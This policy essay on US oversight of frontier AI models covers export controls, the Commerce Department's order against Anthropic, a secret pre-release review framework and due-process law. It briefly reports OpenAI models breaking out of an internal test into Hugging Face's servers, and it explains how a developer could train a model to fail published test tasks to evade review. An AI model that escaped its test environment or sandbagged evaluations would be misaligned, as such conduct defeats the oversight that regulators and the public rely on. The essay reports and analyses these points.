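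Speed is the bigger obstacle. NIST took almost four years to choose Rijndael, while UK AISI's hardest short tasks became too easy within months. A competition for AI tests would have to run continuously, with new tasks replacing old ones several times a year. Each replacement could give officials a chance to move the threshold. To guard against this, they could keep some old tasks in every new set and use them to put the scores on a common scale, as examiners do when a school test's questions change from year to year.

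## Making the rules in public

US agencies normally write binding rules through notice and comment, a procedure that Congress set out in the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The signatories of the open letter did not name it when they asked for rules made in public, but it is the usual American way of doing what they asked. It has five steps:

1. The agency publishes a draft rule in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, and names the law that lets it make the rule.
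2. Anyone may send written comments, usually for 30 to 60 days. The agency puts them online, apart from business secrets.
3. The agency reads the comments, changes the draft where they convince it, and answers the important ones in writing.
4. It publishes the final rule with its reasons, normally at least 30 days before the rule takes effect.
5. People whom the rule harms can challenge it in court. Judges look at the draft, the comments and the answers, and can strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious objection.

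Suppose that after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, the Commerce Department had proposed requiring developers to get a licence for any model that writes a working exploit when asked to repair faulty code. Developers would have had some weeks' warning, perhaps enough to train a filter before a launch instead of after a shutdown. Outsiders could have pointed out that the draft would cover Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that nobody considers a weapon. The department would then have had to raise the threshold or apply the rule to nearly every developer, including Amazon, because the rule would define its scope by kind of model and not by company. If the department had ignored the problem, a judge could have seen that from the record.

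Comments from security researchers persuaded this department to abandon a draft export rule on hacking tools that it published in 2015.

The June order shows how much advance warning can matter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the Commerce Department's export controls. BIS had said that using software over the internet is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Companies relied on these opinions, which were still on the BIS website when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick treated online access to Claude as an export. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the House of Representatives had passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, because the law had not traditionally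 covered it. A department may change its view of a legal question, but notice and comment would have required it to announce the change first and defend it.

### What export law requires

Congress has exempted export controls from most of this. Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. With two narrow exceptions, the U.S. Code exempts the department's work under that Act from the ordinary rules on rule-making and judicial review. The President must still tell two committees of Congress in advance about any proposed amendment to the export regulations, and explain it. One sensible reason for the exemption is that publishing a draft ban on selling a machine to China would give Chinese buyers months to stock up.

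The exemption lets the department skip public comment, but the department can still invite it. BIS did so in July 2024 with *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), which proposed changes to its controls on foreign military and intelligence users. Voluntary consultation can give companies warning and catch mistakes. But it does little for someone who wants to challenge the result, because the ordinary grounds for asking a court to review an agency's reasoning don't apply. A challenger can still argue that officials went beyond the statute, as Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, did in June.

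For one group of technologies, Congress put a comment requirement into the Act itself. Section 1758 is about "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that certain older controls do not already cover. According to the U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*, several departments must identify them together in a regular process led by the President. They must use public and classified information and the views of advisory committees, and the process must "include a notice and comment period". They must also take three factors into account:

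- the development of these technologies in foreign countries
- the effect that export controls may have on their development in the United States
- how effective the controls would be in limiting their spread to foreign countries

These factors cover much of what people argued about in June. The evidence on development abroad was mixed. The Chinese model Kimi K2.7 had found the flaws in Amazon's report, but Mythos was ahead in building exploits. On domestic development, Rozenshtein warns that controls on foreign staff could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix a dangerous model and make it harder for US companies to recruit. On whether controls work, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that the United States cannot use them to stop frontier AI from spreading. BIS has specialists for such questions in its *Emerging Technology Division*, which assesses whether foreigners can get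 a technology elsewhere and works with industry through an advisory committee.

Section 1758 is weaker than the list suggests. Officials must consider the three factors, but Congress did not say how much weight to give each one. It also did not set a minimum comment period or require officials to respond to comments.

Lutnick relied on a later part of the same section. It requires the Commerce Secretary to control technology "identified pursuant to subsection (a)", and allows interim controls, "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". Congress therefore did approve letters to single companies, but for technology that the departments had already identified under subsection (a), which requires public comment. Two Democrats and two Republicans raised this problem on 18 June in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Liccardo,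 2026). They cited the wrong paragraph, but they were right to ask whether the department had followed the process and, if not, what entitled it to skip it.

The department could reply that an interim control is of little use if it must wait for a comment period, so perhaps Congress meant the letters to come first. It could add that in November 2018 it asked for comments on fourteen categories of possible emerging technology, including artificial intelligence. But that notice asked how to identify such technologies and did not identify any. The wording of the statute favours the critics. Their reading is also practical, because the departments can identify a broad class of technology in public once and then control particular products quickly. If the departments had identified models that can build exploits without human help as one such class in the spring of 2026, Lutnick would have had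 a stronger case in June.

### The is-informed letter

An is-informed letter, the kind of one-company licence order that Lutnick sent Anthropic, takes effect when it arrives, and BIS does not publish it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, often before issuing a broader public rule. In August 2022, for example, it wrote to the chip designers Nvidia and AMD, and about six weeks later published restrictions for the whole industry. Used this way, a letter is a temporary restriction while officials write the rule. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) says BIS is sending such letters more often and warns that this makes the requirements more volatile.

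The June letter was much broader than its predecessors. Besides section 1758, Lutnick cited a regulation on military intelligence. The 2024 text of *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* allows BIS to require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will go to the military intelligence services of certain countries. It names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and adds others, such as Iran and North Korea, by reference to a list. Lutnick used the regulation to restrict access for foreign nationals everywhere. Mayer Brown thinks the risk has a factual basis, given what the models can do, but finds no precedent for a worldwide requirement on these grounds. Harvard Law Review adds that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

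The choice of regulation also mattered because BIS reviews licence applications under it "with a presumption of denial". That is a reasonable starting point for a sale to Russian military intelligence, but under the June order Anthropic would have faced the same presumption if it had asked to let a Canadian accountant use Fable 5.

Under the regulation, BIS can also impose such a requirement through a notice in the Federal Register. By sending a private letter instead, Lutnick avoided both publication and public comment. Other companies had to guess from press reports whether their own models were next. Lutnick added to the uncertainty in his 26 June letter partly lifting the order. According to Axios, he wrote that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases", but did not elaborate. If those standards later become the industry norm, Anthropic's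 rivals will have had no say in them.

### Kessler's testimony

Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, answered questions about the order at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing on 14 July. S&P Global (2026) reports that no interagency review had taken place and that Kessler said none was necessary. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but they do not have to approve is-informed letters. Kessler said, "We don't necessarily go through the same kind of interagency process."

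Kessler was probably right about letters in general. In the U.S. Code, Congress says only that export controls "should be consistent" with the procedures for licence applications, and it labels this the "sense of Congress", which is not binding. But his answer is hard to reconcile with section 1758, which Lutnick had also cited, because that section requires several departments to take part in identifying a technology.

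When asked whether the order had followed from the call by Amazon's chief executive, Kessler said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks". When pressed on whether BIS had done the evaluation, he said that another part of the department, CAISI, assessed models. The evaluation may have been real, but in a public rule-making the department would normally have had to describe it, and outsiders could have checked whether it supported the order.

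Kessler expected the government to develop more rules on the release of frontier models, but for now he pointed to the executive order of 2 June, which invites developers to show models to officials up to 30 days before release. Representative Ami Bera, a California Democrat, asked how the government could make the next developer come forward under a voluntary scheme. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Developers therefore have to treat the scheme much like a binding rule. As of late June, according to HSF Kramer, the government had not published the scheme's procedures, standards or definitions.

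Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters rather than transparent rules that apply equally to everyone. Keith Self, a Texas Republican, asked whether Congress should examine the bureau's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler said he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". But in his written statement for the same hearing, *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), he praised an industry-wide rule that bans software from foreign adversaries in American cars from model year 2027 and some hardware from 2030. Several carmakers had already changed their plans in response, which they could do because they knew years ahead what the rule would be.

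### When models change faster than rules

Carmakers plan years ahead, while AI developers release new models every few months. A full round of notice and comment often takes a year or more. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model can complete was doubling every 4.7 months, a pace that would mean almost sixfold growth in a year (2^(12/4.7) ≈ 5.9). Officials who began writing a rule about the best models available one spring might finish it a year later, when cheap models could do the same things. This is the best argument for is-informed letters, which, as Rozenshtein notes, let BIS avoid the delay.

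The department could reduce the delay by putting the procedure in a lasting rule and the tests and thresholds in a separate annex. The rule, adopted after a full comment period, would settle who tests a model, what officials must find before they restrict it, which remedies they must try first and who signs the decision. The department could then update the annex at, say, two weeks' notice. The rule itself would seldom need to change, because matters such as who signs an order do not depend on how capable the latest model is.

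The choice of benchmark in the annex can decide which developer faces a restriction, so officials who could change the annex without consulting anyone could still choose which company to restrict. Two weeks is short, but it gives a rival or a university enough time to notice that a new threshold sits just below one developer's latest score. Officials should also have to explain each change and, except in an emergency, apply it only to models released afterwards.

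Export law already has something similar. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a control on models in "0Y521", a holding category for items that are not yet on the regular control list. An entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to the regular list. BIS used the category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite and aerial images. That control took effect on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment. Every developer could see from an entry for AI models what worries the government, but the entry would not settle whether online access to a model is an export.

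The 2020 control was an interim final rule, which an agency puts into force at once and opens to comment afterwards. BIS often makes rules this way. The military-intelligence controls that Lutnick used in June began as an interim rule, *Expansion of Certain End-Use and End-User Controls* (2021). A more recent one, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts data centres abroad that rent out large amounts of American computing power to Chinese companies. BIS put it on public display on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Comments are open for 60 days, until mid-January. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

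This was almost as fast as a letter and much fairer, because every data centre in the same position faces the same requirement and can read it. But Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) says that some of the changes were unexpected and will have major effects on many industries. Companies must comply while they explain what is wrong with the rule. An agency that has publicly called a rule necessary may also be reluctant to admit a mistake.

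Interim rules can also remain in the regulations after the government abandons them. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, an interim rule that put the weights of some advanced models under export control. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and never enforced it, but didn't formally remove it until the November 2026 rule. The control on weights was therefore still in the regulations in June 2026, when officials were enforcing an unpublished control on model access.

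A third possibility is an emergency order that expires. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes that Congress create an agency with the power to issue one. Faced with a credible and acute threat, the agency would take up to 72 hours to check the claim and could then impose a temporary order. An independent party would have to validate the finding, and the agency would have to publish or record its decision in writing within 30 days. The order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. The burden of proof would stay with the government. Rasser admits that nobody can evaluate a frontier model from scratch in 72 hours, but the agency would only have to check one specific claim against results it already had from routine pre-release testing.

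### The three days in June

Fable 5 was available for about three days before the order, and the White House did not hear about Amazon's jailbreak for the first two. No agency could have finished a notice-and-comment rule in that time. If officials had really believed that thousands of people could now use Fable 5 as a cyberweapon, opening a comment period and waiting would have been irresponsible.

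But the government had much longer than three days to prepare. It had known since April what Mythos Preview could do, and it had reviewed Fable 5 before the launch, as CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank, points out. Two months would have been enough to write an interim rule on the procedure, even if its thresholds were rough.

With such a rule in place, officials who heard from Amazon on 11 June would have had the narrower task of deciding whether this jailbreak gave users an ability above the published threshold. Testers could have compared Fable 5 with GPT-5.5 on the same task within a day or two. Under Rasser's scheme, a narrow jailbreak would normally lead to a patch and closer monitoring, and only an acute threat would lead to an emergency order. If no rule was already in place, issuing an interim one would have been little help. The November rule amended ten parts of the export regulations,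 and officials could not have written anything comparable between Thursday and Friday evening, though they might have managed a short entry in the holding category.

Only an emergency order could have worked at that speed without preparation, and it might not have been shorter than the real one. If the 72-hour check had begun on 11 June, an order could have followed on 14 June, with a written decision due by about mid-July. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on 30 June. An expiry date protects a company against an order that officials forget or prefer not to revisit, but it would not have brought Fable 5 back sooner. Requiring independent validation might have, because the testers would have had to compare Fable 5 with other models before anyone could extend the order.

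The objection from speed is therefore right about decisions on individual models, which officials sometimes have to make before they can consult the public. But the need for speed does not explain why officials had no public procedure already in place, or why Lutnick could not have posted his letter online the same evening.

### What comments cannot fix

Public comment cannot supply knowledge that nobody has. Suppose the department had proposed in April to restrict any model that could finish UK AISI's "The Last Ones". Commenters could have objected that the range had no defenders, but they could not have said how Mythos Preview would do against a defended network. The uncertainty would have been on the record, but the threshold would still have been partly a guess. Officials may also mistake a lack of objections for proof that a test is sound, when few people outside the companies may have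 known enough to object.

Those who do know enough often have money at stake. *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), by Jason and Susan Webb Yackee, examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments on them, and found that only comments from businesses influenced the final rules. The same would probably be true of AI rules. OpenAI can pay lawyers and engineers to write a hundred pages with test results attached, while a hospital that depends on a model may not hear about the draft until the comment period is over. The EU also drafted its code of practice for general-purpose AI in public, and the largest developers could follow every round.

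An agency can reduce this advantage by requiring commenters to disclose who paid for their work and provide the data behind their claims, and by paying independent testers to check the most important claims. It should also answer arguments on their merits, however many people repeat them. None of this helps if the people who receive the comments do not make the decision. BIS is collecting comments on its November rule, but its announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule.

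Private decisions are even easier for companies to influence. Rasser observes that the outcome in June depended on "which chief executive has which secretary's cell phone number". A company that wants to shape a public rule has to put at least part of its case in writing, where rivals and researchers can answer it. Its chief executive can still call a cabinet secretary, so the rule should require officials to record such calls and publish a summary.

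## How much of the criteria may stay secret

A government can publish its rules and still keep some of its tests secret, just as schools publish an exam's syllabus and pass mark but not its questions. US officials, however, have published none of the framework they finished in the summer of 2026 for reviewing the most capable AI models before release, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from leaks.

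### What Executive Order 14409 set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, as the order is titled, he gave several agencies 60 days to prepare two things. One was a classified set of benchmarks for AI models' hacking abilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The other was a voluntary framework for dealing with the developers of such models. It has three steps:

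1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building is a covered frontier model.
2. If it is, the developer gives the government access for up to 30 days before other outsiders get the model.
3. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", which get early access so that they can improve the security of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days end when the partners get the model, and Trump set no limit on how much longer the public may have to wait. A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

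The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The order is somewhat unclear about who then decides whether a particular model is above the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists reads the order as giving the director that decision too, and objects that no outsider could catch a mistake. The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own use for a model that finds unknown flaws.

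Trump wrote that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing, and the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes the scheme as an "early look" for the government. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) calls it "voluntary in form", and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system.

Companies have good reason to take part in the review. Trump's order left the agencies' existing legal powers intact, so a developer that skips the review can still receive an is-informed letter like Anthropic's. It also loses the chance to hear objections before launch. But a developer that takes part gets little protection, because the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. If officials kept a model for 45 days, the developer could not sue them for breaking the order's 30-day limit.

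### A framework that few people have read

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told Axios that the framework had been ready by its 1 August deadline. The official said it was unclassified, but "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft. On 4 August, White House staff went through the framework with a group of invited companies.

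Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a court filing by a nonprofit that is suing to see the framework, summarises what people briefed on the White House meetings told Axios about some of its contents. The framework covers closed models with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, but apparently defines neither the capabilities nor the threat clearly. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment where all access is logged, and even the developer's own employees can make only limited use of it. That limit would hamper developers, who use their newest models in their own research.

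Axios, the Wall Street Journal and *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) all report that the framework exempts open-weight models, at least American ones. There is a practical case for this, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and a voluntary American scheme would not reach them. Delaying only American models could therefore drive customers to Chinese companies. But review before release matters most for models that nobody can recall. If an American company built an open-weight model as good at hacking as Mythos 5, it could apparently publish the weights without any review. The public can debate the exemption only because someone leaked it, even though knowing about it would not help anyone break into a computer.

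On 9 September more than two dozen groups from the left and the right asked the White House to publish its AI framework. They said the government has "a fundamental responsibility to share the parameters of the process" (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). They warned that a lack of accountability would probably reduce public trust in the government (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*). According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, which organised the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology, the groups also argued that Congress needs to see the framework while it considers AI legislation.

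Secrecy also gives an advantage to the companies that have seen the rules. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), the White House largely left smaller and open-source developers out of its previews of the rules. A large company can plan a launch around a month of review, but a start-up with a closed model may learn of the review only after it has promised customers a release date.

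### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and sued them on 1 September. It wanted the text, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the scheme. Its *Complaint* (2026) says the group was not asking for the classified benchmarks or thresholds.

By mid-September the White House science office had handed over 132 pages, nearly all of them blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that two senior science and technology officials, Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions. Protect Democracy's lead counsel told Marcus that secret terms are "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and also allow mistakes that openness could prevent. No evidence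 of corruption has emerged, but outsiders would struggle to find any without knowing the rules.

Protect Democracy then narrowed its request. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the two sides reached an agreement in September, but that the government still declined to produce the key documents. The government answered on 30 October. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that it had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and would release none of them.

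The government did have to list what it was withholding, and the list is informative:

- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July.
- A draft executive order from May is the only record the government cited on its legal authority.
- The other 28 records are emails, and one Commerce Department letter, telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a model early. They date from 25 June to 17 September.

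Officials were therefore already choosing partners five weeks before they finished the framework, and they continued afterwards.

To justify withholding the framework, the government cited national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, commercial confidentiality and the privilege for internal advice. The national security exemption covers only properly classified information, which seems to conflict with what the official told Axios in August. Perhaps the official was mistaken, or someone classified the framework later, or part of it was classified all along. A judge could read the seven pages in private and decide whether they may be withheld, but Bot Mutiny had found no ruling by 6 November. The framework apparently remained unpublished in early December.

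In September Trump and six AI companies signed another voluntary accord. It covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Those mostly concern how companies supervise themselves, and two weeks later Conner was still listing basic unanswered questions about the government's review, including whether developers may share a model with foreign governments during it. If they may not, UK AISI could lose its chance to test American models before release, and the public would lose an independent check on the NSA's results.

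### What secrecy protects

Officials have good reason to keep the test items secret. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, a model counts as covered if it solves more than 50, and someone has posted 30 of the tasks online with their answers. A model that can solve 40% of such tasks on its own may have learned the posted answers in training. It would then solve all 30 posted tasks and 28 of the other 70, scoring 58 instead of 40 and looking more dangerous than it is.

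A developer could also use the published tasks to make a dangerous model look safe. This is the greater worry, because a model with a low score avoids the review. If a model can solve 60% of the tasks, its developer could train it to fail the 30 published ones. Its score would drop to 42%, though it would still be just as good at hacking.

Some test tasks would be dangerous to publish because of what they reveal. A task built on a real, unpatched flaw would show attackers how to find it. If a task imitated a technique that the NSA knows about only from spying on a foreign government, that government could work out how the NSA learned of it. A list of the attacks the US government fears most would also show where American defences are weak.

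These reasons don't justify hiding all the criteria, and secrecy can also weaken security. In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of an internal test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI published a 37-page report on the incident within about six weeks, and METR published its own analysis the same day. Protect Democracy points out that evaluators working on this kind of failure cannot tell whether the government's review tests for it. They may duplicate its work or leave a gap that each side assumes the other has covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation compares this with banking, where outside auditors need to understand what counts as a violation.

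### Which parts to publish

For each part of the criteria, officials should ask what an attacker, or a developer trying to avoid the review, could do with it.

| Part of the criteria | What attackers or evasive developers would gain | When to publish it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope (which models and companies) | Almost nothing | Before the rule applies |
| Type of harm | Little, if the description is general | Before the rule applies |
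| Threshold | Little, without the test items | Before the rule applies |
| Procedure | Almost nothing | Before the rule applies |
| Test items | Answers to train on, and sometimes working attacks | After officials stop using them, if they are harmless by then |
| Results | Some idea of which model to misuse or steal | At the model's release, with details of unpatched flaws held back |
| Reasons | Depends on the evidence | In summary, with the decision |

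The government can safely publish the scope and procedure, because an intruder gains nothing from knowing who signs a decision, how long a review may take or whether open-weight models are exempt. The fact that Google has seen the framework does not prove that publishing all of it would be harmless, since the government can share secrets with companies under confidentiality agreements. But hiding the scope and procedure mainly keeps Congress, small developers and the public from checking whether officials follow their own rules.

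The procedure should state its legal authority. Officials may reasonably keep drafts and legal advice private, since people write more frankly when they expect privacy, but they can name the law they rely on without releasing the draft from May. If they believe a voluntary scheme needs no special law, they could publish that position.

The only type of harm Trump's order mentions is hacking, but the framework reportedly covers national security risks in general, which could include biology. So a company whose model designs proteins can't tell whether it should contact the government. Officials could settle this by naming the broad fields they test, without revealing details such as which water-treatment controller they worry about most.

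Publishing the threshold is harder to justify, and Protect Democracy has not asked for it. Officials may fear that developers would aim just below a published threshold. A developer that does this by making its model worse at hacking has done what the rule was meant to achieve. To lower the score without lowering the ability, it would need to know something about the test's tasks. It might learn this by submitting twenty slightly different versions of the model and comparing their scores, so officials should limit the number of submissions. Knowing that the threshold is 50% on an unseen test would not help an attacker.

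The Biden administration set a precedent for publishing such a number in January 2025. Its AI Diffusion Rule covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and exempted open-weight models. A percentage on a secret test would mean less to outsiders, so the NSA should also describe the threshold in words. It could write, for example, that a covered model can break into a small company's network without human help in at least half of its attempts. The description should be fairly general, because details might reveal which defences the government expects to fail.

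Test results are less sensitive than they may seem. UK AISI and CAISI have published scores, numbers of attempts and the names of their tests without revealing the tasks. Trump's order also lets officials share their assessments with "AI developers and researchers as appropriate". A developer may fairly want to keep an unannounced model secret, but only until launch. Testers who find a flaw in someone else's software can leave the flaw out of the report until there is a patch.

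A public summary of the reasons could be short. In an invented example, the NSA might state that it tested the release version of a model on 80 private tasks and that the model solved 52 of them, or 65%. The 95% confidence interval would be 54% to 75% (Wilson formula), and the threshold would be 50%. The NSA would also state how the model compared with the best one already available and who made the decision. Readers could see that the model's score was clearly above the threshold without learning anything about the individual tasks. A company that wants to contest a decision needs to see more detail than this.

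### Who counts as a trusted partner

Trusted partners get to fix their own systems early. They may also gain commercially, because a security company with a month's head start can sell better products than a rival without one. The Federation of American Scientists says there are no established criteria for becoming a partner.

The 28 withheld records are a clue to how partners are selected. The government says the partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted to the National Cyber Director's office, so a rural hospital that is not already a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic would probably not be considered. Yet elsewhere in the same order, Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

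The Federation of American Scientists proposes that NIST, after consulting the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, publish criteria based on an organisation's function. These might favour organisations that run essential services or maintain widely used software, have the staff to install patches quickly, and can protect the model from intruders. Publishing the criteria would not help a foreign spy. Organisations could then apply, and officials could tell those they rejected which condition they had failed to meet.

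If the names of partners were public, a foreign intelligence service that wanted to use a restricted model could attack the partner with the weakest security. Rivals would also learn who a developer's customers are. But officials who can choose partners in secret can reward friendly companies, and Protect Democracy raises the possibility of favouritism towards companies or countries. Palo Alto Networks and Mozilla have talked publicly about their work with Mythos Preview, so being known as a partner is not always dangerous.

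A reasonable compromise would be to publish the criteria and the number of partners in each industry and country, and let partners choose whether to identify themselves. The full list would go to the relevant committees of Congress and to an inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within. The committees and the inspector general could check whether political donors were getting in ahead of better-qualified applicants.

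### Ways to check what stays secret

People with security clearances who do not work for the NSA could examine the test items. One proposal is to find these reviewers at federally funded research centres. They could take a random sample of the items and check whether each one requires the ability it is meant to measure. They could also check whether the NSA had applied the same threshold to OpenAI and Anthropic. However, the public would have to trust reviewers who cannot show their evidence, and an agency could pick reviewers who will agree with it. It would help to have Congress choose some of the reviewers and to require them to publish at least a yes or no to each question.

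Officials can also prove that they have not moved a secret threshold or swapped the tasks after seeing a model's score. Before the test, they put the tasks, the threshold and a long random number into one file. They run the file through a hash function, a public formula that turns any file into a short string of characters, and publish the string. Later, a judge or a cleared reviewer runs the file through the same formula. If anyone has changed even one digit, the result will not match the published string. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the tasks, and the random number keeps outsiders from finding the threshold by trying every possibility. This would show when officials fixed the rule, but not whether the rule was good.

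Officials can publish old tasks after a delay, since they lose little by revealing tasks they no longer use. Researchers could then look for mistakes in the tasks and judge how good the earlier decisions were. Tasks that officials reuse in new tests have to stay private for longer. Tasks that reveal an unpatched flaw or an intelligence source may have to stay secret for many years, and only cleared reviewers could check them.

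The rule should set dates for these disclosures, because requests under the Freedom of Information Act are too slow. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, the Education Department took an average of 171 days to complete a simple request. Even with a lawsuit, Protect Democracy waited 84 days before its request was refused. The government's first look at a model lasts 30 days at most, so by the time anyone obtained the records of one review, officials could have finished several more.

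## Reasons, evidence and appeal when a model is restricted

A short public summary can tell outsiders why officials restricted a model. The developer needs more than that, because it has to be able to show that the officials made a mistake. The signatories of the open letter asked for transparent enforcement but did not define it. In a single case it comes down to seven elements, listed here with what is publicly known about the Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026:

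| Element | What the developer should get | What Anthropic got on 12 June |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | A statement of the charge, before the restriction if there is time | By its own account, a phone call with a 90-minute deadline, then a letter that took effect at once |
| Written reasons | The facts, and how they meet the legal test | Legal provisions but no facts |
| Evidence | The tests or reports behind the decision | Only "verbal evidence", it says, though it had seen a report that it took to be the basis |
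| Chance to answer | Time to reply, and officials who must consider the reply | Calls that day, whose length the two sides dispute, and meetings from 15 June |
| Separate decision-maker | Someone other than the accuser weighs the evidence | Amazon reported the jailbreak and the department decided |
| Court review | A judge who can check the decision | Very little, because Congress exempted export controls from most of it |
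| Equal treatment | The same rule for equally dangerous models | An order, while GPT-5.5, which found the same flaws, stayed available |

Jeffrey Kessler, the department's export-control chief, told Congress that the department evaluated the risks itself. If it did, then it did best on having a separate decision-maker. The department gave no written reasons, which made the other gaps worse because Anthropic could not know which concern it had to answer.

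### Mathews v. Eldridge

The Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take away anyone's liberty or property "without due process of law". To decide how much process that means, judges use a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge*, a Supreme Court case of 1976. Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits without first holding a hearing. The Court told judges to weigh:

- the private interest at stake
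- the risk of a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it
- the government's interest, including the cost and trouble of the extra safeguards

Eldridge lost because doctors' written reports were usually enough to decide such cases, and officials could repay him later if they had been wrong. But officials had told him in advance what they intended to do and why, and had let him reply in writing before they stopped his payments. Anthropic says it got much less than that in June.

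A model ban affects a large private interest, and the government does not usually repay lost sales. The risk of a mistake is also large when officials rely on one company's report of a jailbreak that is only days old. Officials could easily have reduced that risk by sending Anthropic the allegation in writing and asking whether other models could do the same. The government's interest is harder to assess, because attackers can use the model while officials wait for a reply.

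Suppose, using invented numbers, that a ban costs the developer and its customers $20 million a day and lasts 18 days, for a total of $360 million. If allowing one day for notice and reply lowers the chance of a mistaken ban from 30% to 15%, it saves an average of $54 million (15% of $360 million). If the attack officials fear would cost $50 billion, the extra day is worthwhile unless the model raises the chance of an attack on that day by more than about 0.11 percentage points, or 1 in 900. Fable 5 was probably far below that threshold, judging by Amazon's report, but a model that was helping someone build a pandemic virus could easily exceed it.

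### Ralls v. CFIUS

*Ralls v. CFIUS* is the best-known case on what the government owes a company when it acts for national security. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, decided it in 2014. Ralls, an American company with two Chinese owners, had bought wind-farm projects in Oregon near a Navy training area. CFIUS, the committee of officials that reviews foreign investments, objected, and in 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls to sell. He cited "credible evidence" of a threat but did not reveal the evidence.

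The judges held that Ralls had a right to know about the decision, to see the unclassified evidence behind it and to rebut that evidence. Ralls had already given the committee information about the purchase, but the company could not address the officials' concerns without knowing what they were.

The ruling gave Ralls a chance to see the unclassified evidence and answer it, but did not let it keep the wind farms. The judges did not require officials to show Ralls classified evidence. They also did not decide whether the wind farms were a threat, because Congress had barred courts from reviewing the President's judgement on that. They sent the case back, and the two sides settled in 2015.

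The same court returned to the subject on 18 August 2026, after the Pentagon had listed Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, as a "Chinese military company". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), issued nine days later in one of Anthropic's own cases, summarises the ruling. Before officials label an organisation a national security risk, they must notify it, disclose the unclassified material and let it reply at least in writing, unless they show a particular need for urgency. Hesai won on procedure, but the judges left the label in place while the Pentagon reconsidered. A developer could likewise win its case while its model remains offline.

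An AI developer would face a further obstacle because the Fifth Amendment protects only liberty and property, and the Supreme Court held in 1904 that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreign countries. The Commerce Department could therefore argue that Anthropic had lost nothing it was entitled to. But the June order also ended Anthropic's sales to Americans in practice and kept its foreign employees from using the company's own software, so it was closer to the forced sale in *Ralls* than most export controls are. Export controls are exempt from ordinary court review, but that would probably not block a due process claim, since the judges in *Ralls* heard one despite a similar bar.

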